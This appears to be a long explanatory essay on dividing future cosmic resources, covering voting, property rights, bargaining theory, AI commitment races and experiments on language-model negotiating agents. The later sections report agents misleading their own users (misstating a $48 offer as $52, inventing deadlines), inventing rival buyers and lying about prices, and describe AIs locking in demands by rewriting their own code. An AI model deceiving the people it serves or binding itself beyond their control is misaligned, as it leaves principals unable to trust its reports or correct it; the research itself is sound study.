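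On average, people with the correct view own a thousandth of everything, whether there are ten owners or many. That thousandth can buy a great deal if the other owners will sell distant galaxies cheaply. But with only ten owners, usually none of them holds the correct view, so nobody buys the galaxies on its behalf. Real rulers wouldn't be a random sample, so the odds that one of them holds the correct view could be better or worse. Spreading power also makes it easier to fund goods that many people value a little, provided they can coordinate.

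MacAskill describes two ways power could become concentrated. The company, country or international project that builds superintelligence might become something like a world government, with its governing board making the final decisions. Or a small group might seize resources within our solar system, where the Sun gives out more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

Even when power is spread widely, a majority can ban things that it cares little about and a minority values highly. Forethought's example is that most rich countries make it a crime to distribute MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which arguably do little harm to society. Suppose 99 voters would each gain a tenth of a point from banning Idris's blissful minds, and he would lose 50 points. If the voters owned the galaxies, he could buy some from them. If they only vote on what others may do there, he needs a legal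 way to pay for an exception. Some bans are worth having, though, such as Marta's condition that nobody may fill galaxies with tortured minds, and Idris shouldn't be able to buy an exception to it.

The result of a vote also depends on what it measures. Suppose 60 people think a galaxy should be a nature reserve but hardly mind either way, while 40 people badly want to fill it with happy civilisations. A method that counts judgements about what is right would make it a reserve, while one designed to satisfy preferences would probably fill it with people. Voters may also want to show loyalty to their group, in which case the result is poor evidence of what they want or believe about the galaxy.

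MacAskill thinks most democracies do badly at both tasks. Voters usually choose one candidate from a short list, so a vote gives little information about what they want. Researchers have proposed better methods, such as approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, and assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. As far as he knows, no major institution has adopted these ideas to a significant degree. Changing the voting method shifts power, so people who benefit from the old method resist the change. He concludes that the methods people choose for new institutions could last a very long time.

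### Markets, votes and rights

Goldstein and Salib are more confident in existing liberal institutions. Voting gives groups some influence over decisions, elected bodies can work out explicit compromises, and rights protect minorities. They expect compromise to matter even more in a future with enhanced humans, digital copies of human minds and many kinds of AI, because disagreements will be wider and fighting could be more destructive.

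To guard against the tyranny of the majority, they suggest changing the voting rules or putting some decisions beyond the reach of ordinary laws, as with the US Senate and the Bill of Rights. They think AI will make such limits more necessary. If every AI had a vote and anyone could cheaply make AIs that shared their views, whoever bought the most computing power could win elections. AIs that do a principal's bidding might therefore get no vote, since they would only duplicate their principal's vote.

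People can reach compromises through markets without voting. Under ideal conditions, they keep trading until nobody can gain without someone else losing, and a government can change who ends up rich by redistributing wealth. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to bring markets closer to this ideal by making it cheaper to check quality, detect fraud and enforce contracts. But an efficient outcome can be very unequal. If Idris and Petra both want every galaxy, any division between them is efficient, even one in which Petra has them all. So the efficiency of markets can't justify the starting shares, and correcting them is left to taxes and transfers.

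Democracy can also help when bargaining power changes over time. Goldstein and Salib draw on a model by economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which the poor could revolt this year but probably not next year. The rich promise to share their wealth, but the poor revolt now because they expect the rich to break the promise once the danger has passed. If the rich give them the vote instead, the poor can keep voting for redistribution after the threat has gone. But if AI made revolt impossible, the rich would have no such reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure that this will happen, because new technology could also make ordinary citizens more dangerous to a state.

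The sharpest disagreement is about space. MacAskill expects that, by default, whichever country or company takes space resources first will keep them, and he fears this could waste almost all of their potential value. He suggests requiring international agreement before anyone claims resources beyond the solar system, and barring any single country or company from claiming most of the star systems within reach. He doesn't claim to know how to divide these resources. It isn't clear, for example, whether equal shares, which sound fair, should include future people or digital minds.

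Goldstein and Salib reply that collective ownership gives people little reason to use resources well, and that splitting them into very small shares makes deals expensive and lets individual owners hold out for more. They think clear property rights over medium-sized pieces usually work best, even if the pieces go to whoever arrives first. An owner who refuses to sell does not have a monopoly on better ways of using the resource, and may lose out when others invent substitutes. A democracy can also break up a company that becomes too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil.

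This reply works well if the first claimants are like Marta, who would sell most of what she took, but badly if they are like Petra, who wouldn't sell just because a substitute had lowered the price. A government can break up Petra's holdings only if it is still stronger than she is.

### What a good procedure would have to secure

To reach a future that most principals rate highly, a procedure would have to begin while many different views still have some power. It would need to protect what minorities care about most from people who care little about it, and still let everyone trade. People with modest wants should get what they need early. Forethought notes that a small fraction of all resources might be enough to come close to the best achievable future by the standards of many views. The agreement would also have to last as some parties grew stronger, without making early mistakes permanent.

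These aims sometimes conflict, and MacAskill resolves the conflicts differently from Goldstein and Salib. He would delay large claims in space until people have had time to think. Goldstein and Salib worry that a long pause for reflection would require governments to hold back growth, and an economy growing at 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. They also argue that voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, because they can remove a government when things go badly. That is a good reason to trust elections with reversible decisions, but sending ships to claim distant galaxies may be irreversible.

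They also compare a liberal society with one in which a small group with good morals seizes power permanently. Suppose the group has a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would achieve half of all possible value. The expected result of the attempt is 10 per cent of all possible value. They would choose a liberal society that was certain to achieve 45 per cent, even though a successful seizure would achieve more.

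Whether liberal institutions would survive long enough to do this depends on how easily one party could dominate. Goldstein and Salib point out that no power in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and they doubt that members of a free society would agree to create one. In MacAskill's scenario, one party could dominate without their agreement, because superintelligent systems might soon do more than 99 per cent of the world's work, and whoever controlled them could decide what happened next.

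## Why bargaining can fail when a deal would help everyone

Suppose no party is strong enough to dictate terms, and everyone who should have a say has one. Idris and Petra could still fight over galaxies that both would rather divide. People often miss deals like this, and some writers hope that capable AI representatives would make such failures rare.

### Bargaining without friction

The hope that bargaining will succeed rests on the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, who set out the reasoning in 1960. Under the theorem, if people have perfect information and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the legal rights at the start.

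Suppose quarrying an asteroid is worth $100 million to Petra, but the dust would do $60 million of damage to Idris's computers. If Idris has the right to stop her, she can buy his permission for something between $60 million and $100 million. If he has no such right, he would pay up to $60 million to stop her, and she would refuse. She quarries the asteroid either way, and the law affects only who bears the loss. If the damage were $150 million, she would leave the asteroid alone under either rule.

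Today the cost of arranging a deal often exceeds what the deal is worth. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could make it very cheap to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that people keep to them. An agent could start bargaining over a summer rental a year and a half ahead and hold many negotiations at once, because its time costs almost nothing. Forethought expects more from superintelligent delegates, which could search for as long as needed to find deals that help everyone. Iron-clad contracts would then let people trade without trusting each other.

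Shahidi and colleagues, who leave superintelligence out of their analysis, expect AI to create some new problems. When AI makes it easier to apply for jobs, for example, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to pick the right person. An agent also has to find out what its principal wants. This is fairly easy when the principal is selling a house, since sellers mostly care about the price and how long the sale takes, but a buyer may care about dozens of things and find it hard to rank them.

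Better agents could ease these problems, but not all obstacles come from transaction costs. Goldstein and Salib expect AI to bring the world closer to Coase's conditions, but they acknowledge that information problems can persist even when transaction costs are low. For example, an AI that can draft a sound contract in a second may still have a good reason to hide how much its principal would pay.

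### Hiding what a deal is worth

Suppose Petra owns a shipyard that is worth *c* billion dollars to her and *v* billion to Idris, who might buy it. Each value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each party knows only their own. A sale would help both whenever *v* is greater than *c*, which happens half the time. The average possible gain is 1/6 of a billion dollars, counting cases where no sale should happen as zero.

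They could agree to have their AIs report both values and set the price halfway between them. But if the shipyard is worth 0.8 to Idris, his AI does better by reporting 0.7. He then pays 0.05 less in every sale that still goes through. He loses only the sales where Petra's value is between 0.7 and 0.8, and none of these would have gained him more than 0.05. Petra's AI has the same reason to overstate her value, so they miss some sales that would have helped them both.

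Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values an item more than the seller does, if each side's value is private, the two values are independent, their ranges overlap, and nobody outside adds money.

To see why, suppose a procedure always produced the right sales in the shipyard example. Idris would buy whenever Petra's value was below his, which has probability *v*. If his value rose slightly, he could go on reporting the old one and keep the extra amount each time a sale went through. So for him to report honestly, his expected gain must rise with his value at a rate of at least *v*, which means he must expect to gain at least *v*²/2. This averages 1/6 over all his possible values. For the same reason, Petra must also expect at least 1/6 on average. Together they must expect at least 1/3, but the sales create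 only 1/6 on average, so an outsider would have to supply the rest.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that when both values are spread evenly, the best procedure without a subsidy produces a sale only if Idris's value exceeds Petra's by at least 1/4. One way to run it is for both to submit sealed prices and trade at the midpoint if his is at least as high as hers. In one equilibrium, he offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and she asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. If the shipyard is worth 0.8 to him and 0.6 to her, he offers about 0.62 and she asks for 0.65, so they miss a sale that would have gained them 0.2 in total.

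| Arrangement | How often they trade | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's value | 50% | 100% |
| Best procedure with private values | 28% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 0.5, take it or leave it | 25% | 75% |

The 84 per cent is the expected gain from sales with a gap of at least 1/4, which is 9/64, divided by 1/6. Idris and Petra miss nearly half of the worthwhile sales but lose only about a sixth of the value, because the sales they miss are those with the smallest gains.

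Faster and cheaper AI negotiators wouldn't raise this ceiling, and neither would a mediator who didn't know the two values. *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, a textbook chapter, notes that a third party can help only by subsidising the sale. But the theorem depends on conditions that many bargains over the far future would not meet. Marta has almost no use for a distant galaxy and Idris values it highly, so the ranges of their possible values don't overlap. They can set a price in the gap without knowing anything more about each other. The textbook also cites work by Preston McAfee showing that efficient trade can be possible when people trade in continuous quantities, and billions of galaxies come close to that. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) drops the assumption that an extra dollar is always worth the same to each party. It finds that efficient trade is then usually possible, as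 long as each party's private information doesn't change its wants too much.

Initial ownership also affects whether bargaining succeeds. Suppose Idris and Petra already own half the shipyard each, and whoever values it more buys the other half. Neither AI knows whether it will be buying or selling, so neither can count on gaining by reporting a value that is too low or too high. The calculation that required 1/3 before now requires only 1/12, and the sales still create 1/6, so the person who values the shipyard more can always end up with it. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) studies sales of several assets and finds that spreading ownership helps when the assets are alike. When each party owns a different asset, each is selling one and buying the other, and bargaining can fail again unless the assets are worth more together.

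AI might also remove the secrecy. If Idris's AI could prove what the shipyard was worth to him, he would want it to do so whenever the value was low, because Petra would then lower her price. Once buyers with low values did this, she could assume that anyone who offered no proof had a high value. People would then reveal nearly everything, leaving only the price to argue about. This works only if an AI can show the other side what its principal wants and the principal can't fake the evidence.

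### Why rational parties fight

Secrecy is also one of the standard explanations of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when both know that fighting is costly. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all of the money. War is then worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

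In general, if state A wins with probability *p*, and the two sides' losses from war are *c*_A and *c*_B as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. A stronger army moves the range in A's favour but doesn't eliminate it, and a more destructive war makes it wider. The result assumes that neither side likes to gamble and that they can divide the prize as finely as they like. War is still possible, but an explanation of it has to show why the parties missed every deal in the range. Fearon found three logically sound explanations.

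The first is private information combined with a reason to lie about it. If war costs each state $20 and both are certain of winning the $100, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. The range of acceptable deals disappears even if each puts its chance of winning at only 70 per cent. Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate, so they can disagree only because each knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but a weak state gains by seeming strong, so each has reason to doubt what the other says.

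Capable AI would help with part of this. Two good forecasters with the same evidence should rarely both be sure of winning, so wars that start because people misjudge the evidence should become less common. But each side would still have secrets, some of which lose their value once the other side knows them. If Idris showed Petra his plan for a surprise attack to prove that he could win, she would prepare for it.

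The second explanation is that the parties can't commit to keeping a deal. Suppose A and B have $100 to share this year and another $100 next year. A war costs each side $20, and the winner takes all the money not yet shared. A would have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but B is growing stronger so fast that A's chance next year will be 10 per cent. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 200 − 20, or $160, to A. B could offer A the whole $100 this year, but nothing would make B share next year's money, because A would then expect to win only $10 from a war that cost it $20. A therefore attacks now, which leaves B with an expected gain of zero. Both would have preferred a binding contract that gave A $100 this year and $70 next year, with the remaining $30 going to B.

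Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause a range of problems like this one. Advanced AI could produce such shifts, but it could also supply the missing contract. B could give control of the $70 now to an AI that would pay it to A next year whatever B said. This works only if B can't reprogram or destroy that AI after growing stronger.

The third explanation is that the parties can't divide what they are bargaining over. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold. Fearon thought this explanation the weakest, because parties can nearly always add money or another issue to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to share out construction contracts. The two Spanish candidates could in principle have alternated as king, but nobody would have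 accepted an arrangement that broke so many conventions. AI representatives could easily design and run a fair lottery, but they couldn't make a principal accept one for something the principal held sacred.

### Racing to make the first demand

Binding contracts make some deals possible, but the same technology lets a party bind itself to a demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that wants to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs are negotiating over a resource. Each can create a successor that will insist on 60 per cent whatever happens, but the other needs time to verify that commitment. During the delay both AIs may create such successors, and then find that their demands total 120 per cent.

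To see why an AI might lock in a demand, suppose Idris's and Petra's AIs are dividing 100 galaxies and a fight would leave each side with 20. An AI that hasn't locked in a demand will accept 40 rather than fight.

| | Petra's AI locks in 60 | Petra's AI stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Idris's AI locks in 60 | 20 each | Idris 60, Petra 40 |
| Idris's AI stays flexible | Idris 40, Petra 60 | 50 each |

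Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Idris's AI does better by locking in if it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that Petra's has done so. If both AIs put that chance at one in four, both lock in and their principals lose 60 galaxies between them, even though neither AI has miscalculated or failed to serve its principal.

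The AIs could each add a clause that withdraws the demand if the other AI has made an incompatible one. If both did, they would avoid the fight. But if Petra's AI expects Idris's to include the clause, it can leave the clause out and lock in 60, because Idris's AI would then back down and take 40. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI that foresees this may keep its demand unconditional.

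Kokotajlo (2019) named the problem in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He considered agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and take no account of how a situation came about. He called such agents bullies, because they make threats they expect to work, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they worry about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first controls what the other does. An agent loses the race if it learns about the other's commitment before settling on its own, regardless of which commitment was made earlier in time, so it has a reason to commit before thinking very hard about what the other might do.

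Kokotajlo responds to the objection that a very intelligent AI would never make such a foolish commitment. He argues that it might commit early, while it still knew little, because waiting to become wiser would weaken its bargaining position. He imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but define fairness differently. They meet years later and go to war, though each meant only to defend itself.

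People rarely carry out ruinous threats today, but Kokotajlo argues that AIs might, because an AI may be able to make a lifelong commitment by changing its own code, which a person can't easily do. As a toddler, a friend of his threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her sweets, and he asks how that would have gone if she could have bound herself to it. A powerful AI may also have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He didn't think disaster was the most likely outcome, and he wasn't certain the problem was a big one.

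### Ways out of the race

One reply is that a sensible agent can make greedy demands unprofitable without always refusing them. Suppose Idris's AI thinks an even split is fair. If Petra's AI demands 60 galaxies, his AI accepts with a probability just under three quarters and otherwise fights. Petra can then expect slightly less than 50 galaxies (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20), so her AI would do better to ask for 50. If her AI has already committed to demanding 60, Idris can expect about 35 galaxies, compared with 40 if his AI always gave in and 20 if it always fought.

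DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, objects that this deters only agents that adjust their demands to the policy they expect to meet. Idris's AI won't adjust its policy to Petra's, because that would let her exploit it. Her AI may refuse to adjust for the same reason. The policy would still work if nearly all capable agents settled on it independently, but DiGiovanni sees little reason to expect this. The best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and AIs with different histories may have different expectations. Some may face high-stakes bargains before they are especially good at bargaining.

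DiGiovanni raises a related objection to "updateless" agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning anything that weakened their position. Such an agent can avoid rash commitments by doing what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted. But if two such agents each ignore the other's demand, they are playing Chicken again.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested a way for agents with different ideas of fairness to reach a deal. Each starts with the split it thinks is fair, then offers a series of deals that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side. Suppose Petra's AI thinks she should get 65 galaxies and Idris 35, while his thinks they should get 50 each. At each step, each AI cuts its own side's share by four galaxies and the other's by one. After five steps, both offer 45 for Petra and 30 for Idris. The remaining 25 galaxies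 go unused, which would please Wen, and both principals get more than the 20 each would get from a fight. Petra's AI had no reason to exaggerate. If it had started at 68, she would have ended up with 44, and if it had started at 50, she would have got 50.

This solves the problem if both AIs agree to use the procedure, but DiGiovanni explains why one might decline. Suppose Petra's AI is confident that Idris's AI will back down if a fight is the only alternative. If Petra's AI agrees to the procedure, Idris's AI will know that being stubborn is less dangerous, and may ask for more. Idris's AI could promise to make the same demand either way. But to check that promise, Petra's AI would need to know what Idris's AI would have demanded if Petra's AI had declined, which is harder than checking what it actually demands.

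Another proposal aims to limit the damage when demands clash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, argues that two superintelligent agents can take as long as they need to choose their demands, provided neither models the other closely enough to see its choice first. Each would also commit in advance to a limited punishment. If both ask for 51 per cent of a pie, each destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. They end up with 47 per cent each, so a small overlap in their demands destroys only a small part of the pie rather than all of it.

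Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could gain by adding an exception for any opponent that made itself immovable before knowing about the exception, and giving in to that opponent. This seems to have no downside, because the exception can't have encouraged the opponent to become immovable. But if agents reason this way, becoming immovable is advantageous after all, and the race may start again.

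These arguments are about idealised agents, so they don't show how often real AIs would clash. DiGiovanni expects smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because more agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. The risk also depends on practical details such as the delay in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example. If a court refused to enforce any demand until both sides had seen it, two AIs that relied on the court couldn't lock themselves into a clash by accident. This wouldn't restrain an AI that could bind itself privately or one outside any court's power.

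### Agents that can read each other's programs

AI may also allow commitments that depend on what the other side has committed to. Open-source game theory studies such commitments between agents that can read each other's programs.

Suppose Idris and Petra must each decide whether to build warships. If neither does, they get 50 galaxies each. If both do, they waste resources and get 40 each. If only one does, the builder gets 65 and the other gets 20. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, each is better off building no matter what the other does, so both build and get less than if neither had.

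Now suppose they hand the decision to programs that can read each other before acting. Idris submits a program that builds no warships if Petra's program is identical to it, and otherwise builds them. If Petra submits the same program, she gets 50. If she submits anything else, Idris builds, and she gets at most 40. So she does best by copying his program, and he has no reason to change it either. DiGiovanni credits this idea to McAfee and points out that it needs no unusual theory of rational choice, since each program affects the other in the ordinary way, by being read.

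Requiring identical programs is fragile, since a single extra space would make Idris's program build warships. Researchers have found more tolerant programs. One kind cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Another usually simulates the other program and copies what it does, but sometimes cooperates without checking, which stops the two from simulating each other forever.

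These methods work when both sides want the same deal and lack only a reason to trust each other. They could make an arms control treaty between two states much easier to keep, and would remove Fearon's second obstacle wherever the programs controlled what happened. Idris would have to know that the program he read was the one Petra was running, and that she couldn't override it later. Free-riding would still be a problem in large groups.

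The same methods don't tell the parties which deal to choose. In the 100-galaxy example, where a fight leaves each side with 20, Idris could submit a program that accepts an even split if Petra's program does the same, and otherwise fights. If Petra expects this, her best response is to match it. But a program that demands 60 for Petra and fights if Idris's program doesn't agree would be just as stable, because he would rather have 40 than 20. So would a program for any other split that gives both of them more than 20. If he submits the first program and she submits the second, they will fight even though each can read the other's program perfectly.

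DiGiovanni distinguishes collective action problems, where the parties want the same outcome, from bargaining problems, where they want different outcomes that would each be better for both than fighting. Better technology gives AIs new ways to solve collective action problems, but in bargaining the obstacle is another agent whose abilities are improving too. This is why the Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on safe Pareto improvements, which would make a conflict less damaging even if the two sides never agreed on who should get what.

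## How well AI agents negotiate for people today

AI agents already shop, book meetings and haggle with suppliers for people, so researchers can test how real ones bargain. These agents run on language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most experiments concern prices or job offers, and a few concern political disagreement. The age of the tested model matters a lot, because models from 2024 are far weaker than those from late 2026.

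### Finding the available deals

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 language models with students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. In one test, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiate several terms of a job offer. Each knows only their own scores for the terms, and each cares more about some terms than the other does, so both can gain from a trade. Twenty-three pairs of students averaged 87 per cent of the largest possible joint gain. Each model negotiated 20 times against a copy of itself.

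| Who negotiated | Share of possible joint gains | Share with an added planning routine |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of students | 87% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |

GPT-5 clearly beat the students. GPT-5.2's lead could be due to chance, and the other two models did significantly worse than the students. The planning routine makes a model track what the other side seems to want and set a goal for each round. It helped the weaker models most, and none of the 13 models did significantly worse than the students with it. All four models in the table date from 2025.

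Models from 2024 roughly matched people at bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with each player privately valuing the colours differently. Groups of AI agents running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro played the same games. With three colours, people captured 59 per cent of the possible gains, the AI agents up to 62 per cent, and a statistical program written for the game up to 80 per cent. Nobody could expect 100 per cent, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's result about private values also applies here.

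Agents can add to the gains only if people let them act. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) repeated the chip game with 243 people, who could use an assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game it suggested moves, in another it commented on the player's own moves, and in a third it could take the turn itself. Groups without AI had captured 54 per cent of the possible gains. Letting the assistant take turns raised this by about 8 percentage points, while the other two kinds of help raised it by 3 points or less. The 8-point increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

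Even so, 44 per cent of players said they would choose the assistant that only made suggestions, and 19 per cent the one that acted for them. Players often changed or ignored the suggestions and went back to the cautious trades people make on their own. Time pressure may be part of the reason, since a turn lasted 60 seconds and the assistant took about ten to answer.

AI agents in 2025 were poor at the long searches that Forethought expects superintelligent agents to carry out. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all the customer's requirements. When the market gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When agents ran their own searches, they chose worse from longer lists of results. With 100 results instead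 of three, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they found. They also tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

### Serving the principal

Under American law, a human agent must be loyal to the principal, keep the principal's secrets, report honestly and stay within the authority the principal gave. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), an agent that closes every deal can still violate all of these duties.

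Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* measures how much agents gain for the person they represent. It tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and the older GPT-4.1. In its marketplace, a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent that always runs on Gemini 3 Flash. The buyer's agent scores 1 if it gets the lowest price the seller would accept, and 0 if it pays the highest price the buyer would accept.

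Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, but all four models scored close to zero. GPT-4.1 made little effort in 95 per cent of its negotiations. The other three usually gathered information and made counter-offers, but still got a poor price in about 90 per cent of cases. Instructions to push for the best possible outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12.

Opening offers may explain much of the low scores. Microsoft's sellers always opened with a price above the buyer's limit. By contrast, in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where 18 models ran simulated businesses, accepting a supplier's first quote secured half of the bargaining range, and the models ended up with between 60 and 81 per cent of it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) also found that opening offers shaped the final agreements more than what each side valued.

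In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across eight models and seven games, such as selling a used car or agreeing on an hourly rate. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, which are among the newest in any of these studies. In some runs the agent had only a written description of what its user wanted. In others it could talk to the user, played by another AI model, and needed the user's consent before closing a deal.

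Agents that could consult a user won 13.7 per cent more on average. A conversation at the start alone produced about half of that gain. When the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain disappeared.

The agents also misled or pressured their own users in 14.3 per cent of the games. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal in two minutes unless the user objected, though the game had no time limit. Bad conduct towards the other side, such as inventing rival buyers, happened about twice as often when a user was present. None of this was linked to better results, and it continued when the user sent only stock replies.

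The agents had no reason in these games to deceive the people they served, so the misreports look more like errors than disloyalty. But an agent that misreports an offer in one game out of ten could lead the person it serves to accept a bad deal or refuse a good one. If Marta can't follow the negotiations herself, she would have trouble telling which had happened.

### When one side has the better model

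Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested unequal agents with real goods in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and traded for a week in December 2025 without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the same market. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of the typical price. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for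 $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. These were colleagues trading cheap belongings, so they may not have examined their deals closely.

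In that market, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or sales. Instructions mattered more in a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), where 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations. Those with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals but got less from each one, while those with dominant instructions got more from each deal. The results may differ because the entrants were competing for prizes and had several days to refine their instructions, while Anthropic's staff gave theirs in interviews of under ten minutes.

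People can also do worse than an agent they negotiate against. In *PieArena*, students haggled with GPT-5 over the price of a property, and GPT-5 got 60 per cent of the gains on average. After coaching on bargaining over several terms at once, the students negotiated a job offer of that kind and got 54 per cent, which was not significantly different from an even split.

Models also lied more when they bargained over price alone. When Zhu and colleagues had models negotiate with each other in *PieArena*, o4-mini's lie rate, as judged by another AI, was 6 per cent with several terms at stake and 47 per cent with only the price at stake. Claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check, which makes bluffing easier. The paper's estimates imply that a model that always lied would take about 3 points more of the gains than one that never lied.

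A party might protect itself by training its agent to say no. Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, ran 1,049 games among 15 agents. In each game, one agent held $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, while the other tried to persuade it to give money to a cause. Which model held the money explained 47 per cent of the variation in the amount given, and which model asked for it explained 2 per cent. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22 and 4 per cent.

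The agents that lost least were mostly those that refused the first request. A small model that had been giving away 95 per cent of its money gave away 1 per cent after training on the behaviour of two agents that almost never gave anything. Training can also do the reverse, as with another model that went from giving away 12 per cent to 84 per cent after the researchers trained it to be persuasive.

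In this game the holder had nothing to gain from an agreement, so refusing everything was ideal. An agent that always refused would do badly for Idris if Petra offered a trade that helped them both.

### Keeping to the agreement

Project Deal is the only one of these experiments in which people had to carry out what their agents had agreed. They brought in their belongings and exchanged them, including a snowboard that an agent had bought for someone who already owned the same one. Two employees whose agents had arranged a day out with a dog also went through with it. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone backed out.

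This is weak evidence about whether people would keep larger bargains. The participants had volunteered, worked in the same office and were spending money that Anthropic had given them. Breaking a promise to a colleague over a bag of ping-pong balls would have been awkward and gained them almost nothing. In the other experiments, a program worked out each side's payoff at the end, so nobody had a chance to break the deal, and the results can't show whether Petra would give up a galaxy because her AI had promised it.

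### Moral and political disagreements

The largest experiment on opposed views used Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that works for a whole group instead of representing one person in it. Each member of the group writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members then criticise the leading statement, and the machine revises it.

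*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes tests of an AI mediator with 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023. Participants rated its statements as clearer, fairer and more informative than those of human mediators. Their views also moved closer together than in discussions without a mediator. More than 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The models are more than three years old, so newer ones might well do better.

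The machine's statements took account of minority views, but *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) argues that they did so only on average, with no guarantee for any particular group. Wen could still be in a group whose statement leaves out her views.

Agreeing on a statement is also much easier than making a deal. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that the common ground the machine aims for consists of claims people accept for the sake of the conversation without necessarily believing them. Idris and Wen might both endorse a sentence about the value of nature and happiness and still disagree about what to do with every galaxy. The paper suggests using mediation to clarify where people disagree before they vote or negotiate.

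Agents can also speak for people who are absent. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website where an agent interviews its user, remembers the answers and later writes opinions in debates on the user's behalf. The agents rank possible group statements, and the site publishes the one with the broadest support. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents and 140 debates.

The opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.75 compared with 0.65, where 1 means identical in meaning. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, but the agents may have been filling gaps in what they knew about users with the model's own views. That would make people seem to agree more than they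 do and hide the differences that make moral trade possible, like the one between Victoria and Paul.

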